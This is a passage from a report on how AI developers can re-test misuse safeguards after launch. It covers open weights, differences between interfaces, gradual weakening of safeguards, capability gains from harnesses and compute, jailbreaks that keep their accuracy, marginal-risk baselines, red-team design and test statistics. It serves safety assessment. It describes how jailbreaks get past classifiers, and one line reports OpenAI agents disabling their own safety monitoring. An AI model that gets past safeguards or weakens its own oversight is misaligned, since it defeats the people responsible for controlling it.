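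Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This compares the models' hacking ability but not their safeguards, and the public can use those closed models only with safeguards on. When government agencies compared the earlier Kimi K3 with closed US models, they tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off, according to the news site TechInformed. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. An open model could therefore be somewhat less capable than a closed one and still add more risk.

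Moonshot deserves credit for publishing scores with and without the safeguard, which few developers do. A developer with a stated tolerance could use such a comparison to decide whether the reductions were large enough.

### New interfaces, tools and partners

Safeguards can also differ between ways of using the same hosted model. A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 led to a public argument about such differences. The danger was wrong voting information, which is far from large-scale harm, but the same question arises for any safeguard.

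The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test that put common voter questions to seven AI products and had collected more than 150,000 answers by late October. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or out of date. The figure was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

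Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because some election safeguards are part of a product rather than the model. Anthropic uses banners with voting information from the organisation Democracy Works, according to Tech Policy Press. People who use Claude through another company's software don't see the banners in Anthropic's app. But if the testers are right, the extra safeguards on the web made little difference to these answers. Running the same questions through both interfaces in the same week and publishing both error rates would settle most of the dispute.

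A Meta spokesperson made the same argument in 2024, calling a similar test "meaningless" because the testers had used developer interfaces, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* Proof News replied that many companies build apps on those interfaces, so voters may be using the models without knowing it. The research group AlgorithmWatch has pointed out that tests run only through developer interfaces cannot fully reproduce what users see. Both points are reasons to test each interface separately.

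Responses can also vary by language. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This gap made the products less useful in Spanish, but a gap in a safeguard against misuse could equally mean that harmful requests succeed more often in one language. A developer that measured effectiveness only in English would not detect the gap.

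New tools can undo a safeguard without any change to the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when someone or something, such as a search tool, supplied it with the question. A defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material helped with this problem, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. If a developer relies on missing knowledge as a safeguard and later connects the model to the web, earlier measurements of that safeguard no longer apply.

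Partners' products mainly affect account bans and monitoring. A partner may send all of its users' requests through a single business account. Unless the partner also gives the developer a way to tell those users apart, the developer can't distinguish one persistent attacker from thousands of ordinary customers, and it can't reasonably ban the whole business for one user's behaviour. Without bans, an attacker's project takes less time, even if the partner's classifier blocks as many requests as before.

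### The operator's own changes

Developers also weaken safeguards, usually for sensible reasons. Blocking harmless requests annoys paying customers, and monitoring costs money and slows the product down. After launch, developers hear complaints about blocked requests every day but can't see the harm that the safeguards prevent.

Loosening a classifier to reduce false positives can make it miss more jailbreaks. For the fixed detector that Piet and colleagues tested, cutting false positives to a tenth roughly doubled the share of jailbreaks it missed. That may be a good trade for a classifier that exceeds its safety target by a wide margin, but someone has to check that the margin exists.

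*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes practical drift, in which small, unchecked trade-offs between safety and performance gradually use up a system's safety margin. Denney and Pai compare it to driving above the speed limit because the rest of the traffic does. In their example, the operator of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway wants to get more aircraft through in good weather. The operator might let the aircraft stray a little further from the centre line, or wait longer before switching off the automatic steering. Both changes break conditions in the original safety argument. But performance improves and no accident follows, so people stop seeing the changes as violations and may relax something else. The risk rises above the approved level without anyone trying to get round the rules, while the aircraft appears to be as safe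 as before.

The invented model could drift in the same way:

| Change | Effectiveness | Residual risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 98% | 0.004 |
| Looser classifier threshold, to reduce complaints | 97% | 0.006 |
| Lighter screening for a coding product, to speed it up | 96% | 0.008 |
| Fewer stored conversations checked, to save money | 94.5% | 0.011 |

No single change causes a loss of more than one and a half points, so a manager who compared each one only with the version just before it might reasonably approve all three. Together, though, they take the model past its tolerance of 0.01. A year without a large-scale harm would not show whether the model was still within that tolerance, because the chance of such a year was 99.6% at launch and is still 98.9% after all three changes.

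Accidents are too rare to give a warning, so Denney and Pai propose measuring the barriers themselves. They start from a limit on the final harm, such as one runway overrun per million taxi operations, and derive a limit for each barrier, such as how often the automatic steering may fail to switch off. They also want operators to work out which barriers they can safely relax, so the method allows some trade-offs. An AI developer could similarly track how much headroom remains by estimating how much each proposed change would reduce effectiveness and comparing the running total with the control target.

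Such a budget works only if the developer knows about every change. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

A model that kept learning from its users would change without anyone approving the changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this could weaken refusals. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from what satisfies users will gradually refuse less, including when an attacker makes the same objection. Test results would start to go out of date as soon as people used the model, and frequent testing might not fully solve this, because the model could also learn from the tests. One proposal is to limit how far the model may move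 from its tested state and re-test it automatically when it passes that limit. In January 2026, when the Initiative's piece appeared, leading models did not yet learn this way on any large scale, and developers still updated them in separate steps that they could test one at a time.

### What to re-test after a change in access

Time since the last test is a separate reason to re-test. The table covers changes in access and in the product.

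| Change | Safeguard it removes or weakens | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Refusals, sometimes by accident | Harmful requests to fine-tuned copies, including copies trained on harmless data; the classifier without help from refusals |
| The developer publishes the weights | Classifiers, bans, monitoring and most patches | Dangerous capabilities after determined tampering by outsiders, before publication |
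| A developer interface opens | Banners and other features of the chat product, possibly classifiers | The same requests through both interfaces |
| The model gets web search or other tools | Protection from missing knowledge | Dangerous capabilities with the tools switched on |
| A partner puts the model in its own product | Bans and monitoring of individual users | Attacks through the partner's product, including the time that bans add |
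| The product launches in a new language | Refusals and classifiers tested mainly in English | Attack success rate and false positives in that language |
| The operator loosens a threshold or cuts monitoring | Part of the headroom | Overall effectiveness, compared with the control target and the launch result |
| The model starts learning from users | Refusals, gradually | The current copy, whenever it moves a set distance from the tested one |

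## How growing capabilities raise the level of protection required

The risk a model would pose without safeguards can grow after launch as people find better ways to use it. A developer can therefore miss its control target even if it leaves the product alone and every safeguard works as well as it did on launch day. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk continuously, points out that a model's risk can change with computing resources and conditions of use.

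For the invented model, 98% effectiveness is no longer enough once the risk without safeguards passes 0.5 harms a year (0.01 ÷ 0.02), which is 2.5 times its level at launch.

| Unsafeguarded risk per year | Growth since launch | Control target | Residual risk at 98% effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 95% | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 96.7% | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 98% | 0.010 |
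| 1.0 | 5 times | 99% | 0.020 |
| 2.0 | 10 times | 99.5% | 0.040 |

Each doubling of the unsafeguarded risk halves the share that the safeguards may let through. Raising effectiveness from 95% to 99% means letting through a fifth as much. If the safeguards have weakened since launch, the unsafeguarded risk has less room to grow. At 96% effectiveness, it can reach only 0.25 harms a year, a quarter above its launch level.

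### Better software around an unchanged model

A language model can use only the tools, memory and instructions provided by the software around it, called a harness or scaffold. A better harness can raise the model's scores without retraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of such improvements, estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect as each one. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase.

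Some of the largest recent gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that lets GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's harness it scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $7,000 less, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. OpenAI's harness relies on features that any outside developer can use.

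Other comparisons have found much smaller differences between scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two elaborate commercial coding products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds and found no significant difference in the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete with each. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in three harnesses and found that pass rates differed by at most eight percentage points, although the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. A harness that uses fewer tokens costs less to run, which could still matter to an attacker with little money.

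Improving a harness probably produces large gains when the original harness limited the model. In one case from *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a harness used its second search to repeat the original question, so in all 128 attempts the model failed to find a document it needed. A developer that tests with a good harness before launch should therefore see smaller capability gains afterwards.

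For misuse, the most relevant measurement comes from *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which studied how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without a stronger model or outside expertise. The agent solved 58% of a set of tasks from a high-school hacking competition on the first attempt. Less than $36 of computing raised its performance by more than 40%. The gains were largest where the agent could start again after a failure. Real attackers can start again if they have their own copy of a program, but not if a login page locks them out.

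The unsafeguarded risk could rise by much more or much less than a test score, so none of these percentages is its growth rate. *Elicitation or Expansion?* found that better harnesses mostly make models succeed more often at tasks they could already sometimes do. This matters a great deal when an attack has many steps. If an attack needs ten successful steps in a row, with no retries, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes 11% of attacks, while one that succeeds 90% of the time completes 35%. If the invented model's risk rose in the same proportion, it would exceed 0.5.

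### More computation per answer

People can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit repeated answers. The average gains beyond the usual budget varied widely between subjects:

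| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

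Scores on the two software benchmarks may have changed so little because those benchmarks already had large budgets. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain on hacking tasks by how long the same work would take a human expert. With 80% reliability, the best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours on a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours on 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a test with a small budget understates the newest models' capabilities most.

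More computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. It may help less when feedback is slow or noisy, as it is in much laboratory work. So a developer shouldn't assume that a gain measured on hacking tasks also applies to work on biological weapons.

Some of this apparent growth reflects an error in the launch test. If a model could always do a task with 50 million tokens but the developer tested it with only 2.5 million, the control target was already too low at launch. But the risk can also grow while the model's ability at each token budget stays fixed, because more people can afford the larger budget as tokens get cheaper.

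### Updates under the same name and newly discovered uses

Companies sometimes replace a model with a stronger version without changing its name, so the name alone doesn't show whether the model has changed. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at an attack that no model had completed before.

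In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This trend compares successive models, so it doesn't apply to a model that stays the same. But suppose the invented developer kept releasing its latest model under the same name, and the risk without safeguards doubled at that rate too. Its 98% would then stop being enough after about six months, though nobody has shown that risk grows this way.

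Even if the model and its tools stay the same, someone may discover a harmful use that the original risk model left out, including by combining models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that two models with different strengths may enable more harm together than either does alone.

A new use is especially dangerous if the safeguards don't cover it. The invented model's residual risk at launch is 0.004 harms a year, which leaves 0.006 of the tolerance unused. If the existing safeguards removed 98% of the risk from the new use, its risk before safeguards could be as high as 0.3 harms a year without the total exceeding the tolerance. If they removed none of it, the limit would be only 0.006. That is 3% of the original unsafeguarded risk, so a test that looked for large increases in capability could easily miss an increase that size.

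### The jailbreak tax

Developers have had some reason to hope that a jailbroken model would be less useful to an attacker, because many jailbreaks make the prompt long and convoluted, which can make the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Because it is hard to grade instructions for a weapon safely, they trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, then jailbroke them and graded the answers. Across the eight jailbreaks they tested, the largest drop in accuracy was 92%.

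The jailbreak tax has since shrunk as models have become more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from outside testers and expert red teams. The tests were five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, much as a determined attacker would. The table shows accuracy before and after jailbreaking on three of the five tests, and the average share of accuracy lost across all five. It leaves out Sonnet 4, whose loss was between those of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

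| Model | Science reasoning (GPQA Diamond) | Biology knowledge (WMDP Bio) | Laboratory planning (CloningScenarios) | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 65% → 39% | 82% → 55% | 58% → 40% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74% → 57% | 86% → 78% | 67% → 48% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83% → 69% | 89% → 82% | 76% → 63% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 86% → 71% | 89% → 84% | 76% → 63% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92% → 87% | 90% → 88% | 97% → 73% | 8% |

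With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The last two rows show the same model with different amounts of computation. More thinking raised its ability and reduced the average tax, so a developer who allows longer reasoning may increase the risk in both ways.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that required more reasoning, and on the laboratory planning test even the strongest setting lost a quarter of its accuracy. In a preliminary experiment with nine jailbreaks, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals fell by an average of 40% on agentic biology research tasks. Zhu and colleagues had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to agentic tasks, though, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

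Averages across the 28 jailbreaks also matter less than they seem to, because most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The strongest one got past them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. It reduced accuracy by less than 5%, and the versions that evaded the classifier best reduced accuracy no more than the others. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore lose almost no accuracy. The results cover one company's models and harmless questions, but Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should not count on a jailbreak reducing accuracy unless they have tested that particular model, jailbreak and task.

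Suppose the invented developer did count on jailbreaks making answers less accurate. Its red team found that jailbreaks could let through 3% of the risk, and the developer lowered this estimate to 2% because jailbroken answers had been a third less accurate on an older model. If they are only 8% less accurate on the current model, jailbreaks could let through about 2.8% of the risk. The safeguards are then 97.2% effective instead of 98%, which still meets the 95% target, but they stop being enough at an unsafeguarded risk of 0.36 instead of 0.5.

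More capable models can also help attackers find jailbreaks. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an AI attacker's success rate rose clearly as it made more attempts against the target model. Cheaper computation therefore makes jailbreaking a model less expensive, in addition to increasing what the jailbroken model can do. Developers can run the same kind of attacker before launch, but this helps only if they fix the weaknesses it finds.

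### When other models can already do the same

So far the example includes all the harm that people could do with the model, but some of them could get the same help elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a new open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, and Anthropic used it when it called the Fable 5 bypass minor.

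How much risk a model adds therefore depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares each model with a world without language models, a baseline that doesn't change when competitors release new models. A moving baseline includes whatever is already available. Suppose the invented model's unsafeguarded risk has reached 0.5, but 60% of it comes from people who would switch to an equally capable model with no safeguards. Measured against the moving baseline, the model adds only 0.2, and its control target returns to 95%.

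The case for the moving baseline is that stricter safeguards cost money and block harmless requests, and they prevent little harm if attackers can go elsewhere. A fixed baseline could also put careful developers at a disadvantage when others take fewer precautions, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, six companies had indicated in their safety policies that they considered competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax safeguards only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the competitor it was responding to.

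Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can check such a condition. A developer would have to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, yet it struggles to measure either for its own model. Attackers would also have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. For accidental harms, such as bad health advice, a second, equally unsafe product still exposes more people.

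A more basic objection is that total risk can keep rising while each developer's share looks small. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model adds 0.009 harms a year compared with what people could already do. Each developer stays within a tolerance of 0.01, but after the tenth release the total increase is 0.09, nine times the tolerance. Measured against a fixed baseline, the second release would have exceeded the tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that companies could each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to.

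Marginal-risk accounting works even less well when developers' risks overlap. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's share should be between a third and a tenth of the total risk, which isn't small enough to make an unacceptable risk acceptable. A reader disputed the arithmetic, and the share can be much smaller. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would be 99.2%. Removing any one of them would lower it only to 96%, so each could describe its contribution as about three percentage points. The three contributions would add up to less than 10 points, and no developer would be answerable for the rest of the 99.2%.

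The argument for a moving baseline is most convincing when the alternative is an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. A competitor's hosted model is a weaker reason to relax safeguards, since the competitor could soon fix its own and leave the developer that relaxed as the easiest target. Two developers could also keep using each other's weak safeguards to justify their own, even though either could tighten them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits the decline, but it still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard.

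*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use. Reporting marginal risk against both would be better still. The post-AI baseline helps a developer judge whether a particular safeguard still prevents much harm, but a tolerance meant to limit total risk needs the pre-AI baseline, because the post-AI one rises with every release.

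## Choosing what to measure again after launch, and reading the results

Suppose the hypothetical developer tests its safeguards again six months after launch and measures 96% effectiveness instead of 98%. The safeguards may have weakened, or the second test may have used harder requests, more skilled attackers or a stricter grader, in which case the product could be as safe as before. The developer can tell these explanations apart only if it recorded at launch how it ran the first test.

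### What to write down at launch

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans how to reassess them after launch, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, both at launch and afterwards. Good results at launch are therefore not enough without a plan for re-testing.

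The first step matters most for later comparisons. A usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The institute suggests turning such a rule into a requirement on the safeguards, namely that they must prevent users from doing so, and adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, also want red teams to test against clear product safety specifications before abstract ethical principles. "Prevent" is still too vague to re-test, so the record needs numbers too:

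| What to record | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | A person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 |
| Harmful requests | 400 requests covering each step of the route to harm, 100 of them hidden from the people who train the safeguards |
| Access route | The chat product, with a separate entry for the developer interface |
| Safeguard version | Model snapshot, classifier version, blocking threshold and ban rules |
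| Grading rule | The grader and its version, what counts as a harmful answer, and how many attempts each request gets |
| Required value | 95% effectiveness, and the method for converting test results into effectiveness |
| Confidence | 95% confidence that the true value is above the requirement |

The access route needs its own entry, and GovAI recommends a separate report for each major configuration. Tests for a single launch can also cover different safeguard versions. Anthropic's 2025 report on the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 includes large-scale human red-teaming of earlier classifier versions, and automated tests and further red-teaming of the pre-release classifiers. A later test should be compared with the results for the version that Anthropic released.

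The number of attempts per request can change a result more than a jailbreak does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method collected 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the highest-scoring answer was harmful, while the second collected only one answer. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. They also sent requests without a jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each, and succeeded on 83% of them. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model with a similar number of tries. A developer that allowed one attempt per request at launch and 50 in the re-test would measure a large drop in effectiveness even if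 the safeguard worked as well as before.

### Four ways to measure the same safeguards

| Measure | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate on a fixed set of requests | Cheap comparisons after every change | Attackers who change their approach when they fail |
| Attack success rate under adaptive attack | Attackers who learn from refusals | Whether the successes come from one universal jailbreak or many narrow ones |
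| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | The cost of the worst kind of failure | Narrow jailbreaks, and people who copy a published one |
| Evasion-cost curve | How much help an attacker gets for a given effort | Requests outside the test set, and attackers unlike the testers |

Expert hours are easy to understand but very noisy when they come from one person. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of searching, and finds one after ten hours. The 90% confidence interval for the average time such experts need is then 3 to 195 hours. If another expert needs five hours at the re-test, the developer learns almost nothing about whether the safeguards have weakened.

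Clymer and colleagues propose an evasion-cost curve, which keeps more of the information. Each red-team member gets a set of harmful requests and tries to get them answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The curve plots how many requests the member has gotten the model to fulfill against the time they have spent getting past the safeguards.

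The shape of the curve of requests fulfilled over time matters as well as its end point. One tester might fulfil five requests every ten hours and have 20 after 40 hours. Another might get nothing for 35 hours and then fulfil 20 in the last five. Both average one request every two hours, so an average or a success rate would not show the difference. But the second tester has probably found a universal jailbreak, and anyone who copies it can skip the first 35 hours.

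The curve also gives the delay that safeguards add to an attacker's project, which was 60 days in the earlier example. If a re-test finds that the delay has fallen to 30 days, a project takes 50 days instead of 80, and the developer can ask how many attackers would keep going for 50 days. This makes the curve the best of the four measures for checking a control target. It is also the most expensive, because several skilled people have to work for weeks, and the developer must still extrapolate from their results to everyone else. It probably makes sense to run block-rate tests constantly and use the results to decide when to pay for a new curve.

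### Where the evidence comes from

A fixed regression test sends the same harmful requests and known jailbreaks to the product after every change. It quickly catches accidents, such as an update that switches off a classifier, but it can't find weaknesses that those requests don't cover. Its score also tends to drift towards 100% as developers fix the failures it finds.

Bounties bring in people the developer would never have hired. Anthropic, for example, opened a HackerOne programme for Fable 5 through which security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. A month with no reported jailbreaks is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody could break the safeguards, perhaps few people tried, or perhaps someone found a jailbreak and sold it elsewhere. A developer can narrow down the explanation by recording how many people took part and for how long. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and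 colleagues' example also buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford, and a falling price would itself be a warning.

Samples of real traffic are the only direct evidence of what attackers do, but successful attacks are rare among ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 is a successful jailbreak, a random sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. When a sample that size contains none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 jailbreaks a day on a service with a million daily conversations. Developers therefore look mainly at conversations that a classifier flags as suspicious, which leaves out any attack the classifier doesn't flag. A small random sample is still worth reading as a check on the classifier. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI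 systems as nascent.

A fresh red team costs more than the other three sources but is the only one that can produce an evasion-cost curve on demand. Clymer and colleagues give detailed advice on how to set one up:

- The developer hires contractors for their record of getting past safeguards, and adds participants from a public competition for variety.
- It pays bonuses for success, and team members own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the model to stay on sale.
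- The team has at least the information and resources that a novice attacker would have, including the internet, other AI models and a cash budget.
- Testers must also avoid account bans, because a method that gets an account closed is worth less to an attacker.

The time penalty for a ban comes from a separate test, in which a second team works out how long it takes to get a new account. Experts adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods the team can't try.

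Some of this advice makes repeated tests harder to compare. Clymer and colleagues would drop contractors who do much worse than the rest, which keeps people motivated but also makes the team stronger over time. Returning testers will also remember answers from last time, so they can more easily tell when the model has given a correct one. One solution is to give every tester the answers from the start, which makes the task easier than an attacker's, but by the same amount in each round. To tell whether the team has become stronger or the safeguards weaker, the developer could keep a working copy of the launch version and have the new team attack both that copy and the current version. If the new team breaks the old copy faster than the previous team did, the team or its methods have improved.

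### How many attempts a re-test needs

When every attempt in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence, roughly 3/*n*. After 300 attempts with no successes, that rate is about 1%.

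Detecting a change takes more work. Suppose the launch success rate was exactly 2% and the developer wants to notice if it reaches 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The standard formula is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. With 2% and 5%, it gives about 190 attempts. In practice, the developer could make 200 attempts and investigate if eight or more succeed. A 2% rate would trigger this rule 5% of the time, and a 5% rate 79% of the time.

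Detecting a smaller rise, such as from 2% to 3%, takes many more attempts, about 1,400. Because the launch figure is also an estimate, a fair comparison of two tests needs about 460 attempts in each to detect a rise from 2% to 5%. A developer that made only 200 attempts at launch can't add more later unless it has kept a copy of the old safeguards to attack again.

The same uncertainty determines whether a result meets the control target. For simplicity, suppose that the share of attempts the invented model blocks equals its effectiveness. In each of these tests it blocks 98%:

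| Attempts | Successes | Share blocked | 95% lower bound | Above the 95% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 98% | 90.9% | Not shown |
| 100 | 2 | 98% | 93.8% | Not shown |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 95.5% | Yes, barely |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% | 97.1% | Yes |

The developer should compare the target with the lower bound, because it has to show that risk is within the tolerance. If it used the measured 98% instead, a test with 50 attempts would count for as much as one with 1,000, and the easiest way to pass would be to test less. With the lower bound, a small test is inconclusive and the developer has to collect more evidence. The bound covers only chance variation in the sample, so errors in the risk model or the choice of requests need a separate margin.

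A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. At 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

### Why real attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In a real test, 300 attempts might be 30 tries at each of ten requests, and a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. The upper bound after 300 failures then rises from 1% to nearly 7%, which is too high for the invented model. Testing more requests with fewer tries at each would give a tighter bound for the same money.

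Attackers also learn from their failures and copy each other's successes. The 87% could therefore be too high or too low for a particular person. Suppose 2% of jailbreaks always work and the rest never do. Someone who picks one at random and tries it 100 times has a 2% chance of success, but someone who has found one that works will succeed every time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of this unevenness. Instead of recording only whether a request got a harmful answer, they estimate the probability that it would. For requests with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

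1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

and much of it often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities. The highest probability found grows predictably as the number of requests increases, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right answer in 86% of their forecasts about misuse.

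Extrapolation is valuable because deployment involves far more requests than any test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output means an average of one a day on a service with a million daily requests. But a tenfold error is large when the tolerance is only two and a half times the residual risk, as it is for the invented model at launch. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests after launch resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. Their method can forecast how often known kinds of attack will succeed at scale, but a new universal jailbreak would invalidate the forecast.

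### How re-tests mislead

#### Safeguards trained on the test

If developers train a classifier on the requests they later test it with, the score will rise even if the classifier is no better at stopping new attacks. This can happen by accident when the requests are public. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. The classifier that did best on the published prompts scored 91.0% on them and 33.8% on the new ones. The new prompts were also subtler, so training on the published prompts may explain only part of the drop. In *GuardNet* (2026), a detector got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 examples it had not seen.

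This is why the launch record includes 100 hidden requests. A developer can test with the other 300 as often as it likes and save the hidden ones for occasional checks. If the block rate rises on the 300 but not on the 100, the safeguards have been fitted to the 300 requests and have not improved more generally. Red-team results need similar protection. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer trains on the red team's successful attacks only through the patching process it uses for jailbreaks found in the wild, so the red team's results reflect how patching would work in practice.

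#### Tired or conflicted red teams

When a red team succeeds less often, the developer can't tell from that alone whether the safeguards have improved or the testers have lost interest. Clymer and colleagues warn that red-team members may get bored and stop looking for new attacks, or hold back because they want the launch to go ahead. Holding back may become a bigger problem after launch, since a bad result could now force the company to withdraw a product that earns money. One inexpensive check is to plant a known weakness in a copy of the system, without telling the team, and see if they find it. If they miss it, the developer has reason to doubt that they would have found a real one.

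#### Changed graders

Nobody can read every answer in a large test, so developers usually have a language model decide which are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the resulting error:

measured success rate = (true rate × share of harmful answers caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers flagged)

When true success rates are low, nearly all answers are harmless, so harmless answers flagged by mistake can make up most of the measured rate. Suppose the true rate at launch is 2% and the grader catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 3% of harmless ones. The measured rate is 4.7%. Six months later the developer switches to a better grader that still catches 90% of harmful answers but flags only 1% of harmless ones. If the true rate has meanwhile doubled to 4%, the measured rate is 4.6%, and the report would show a slight improvement.

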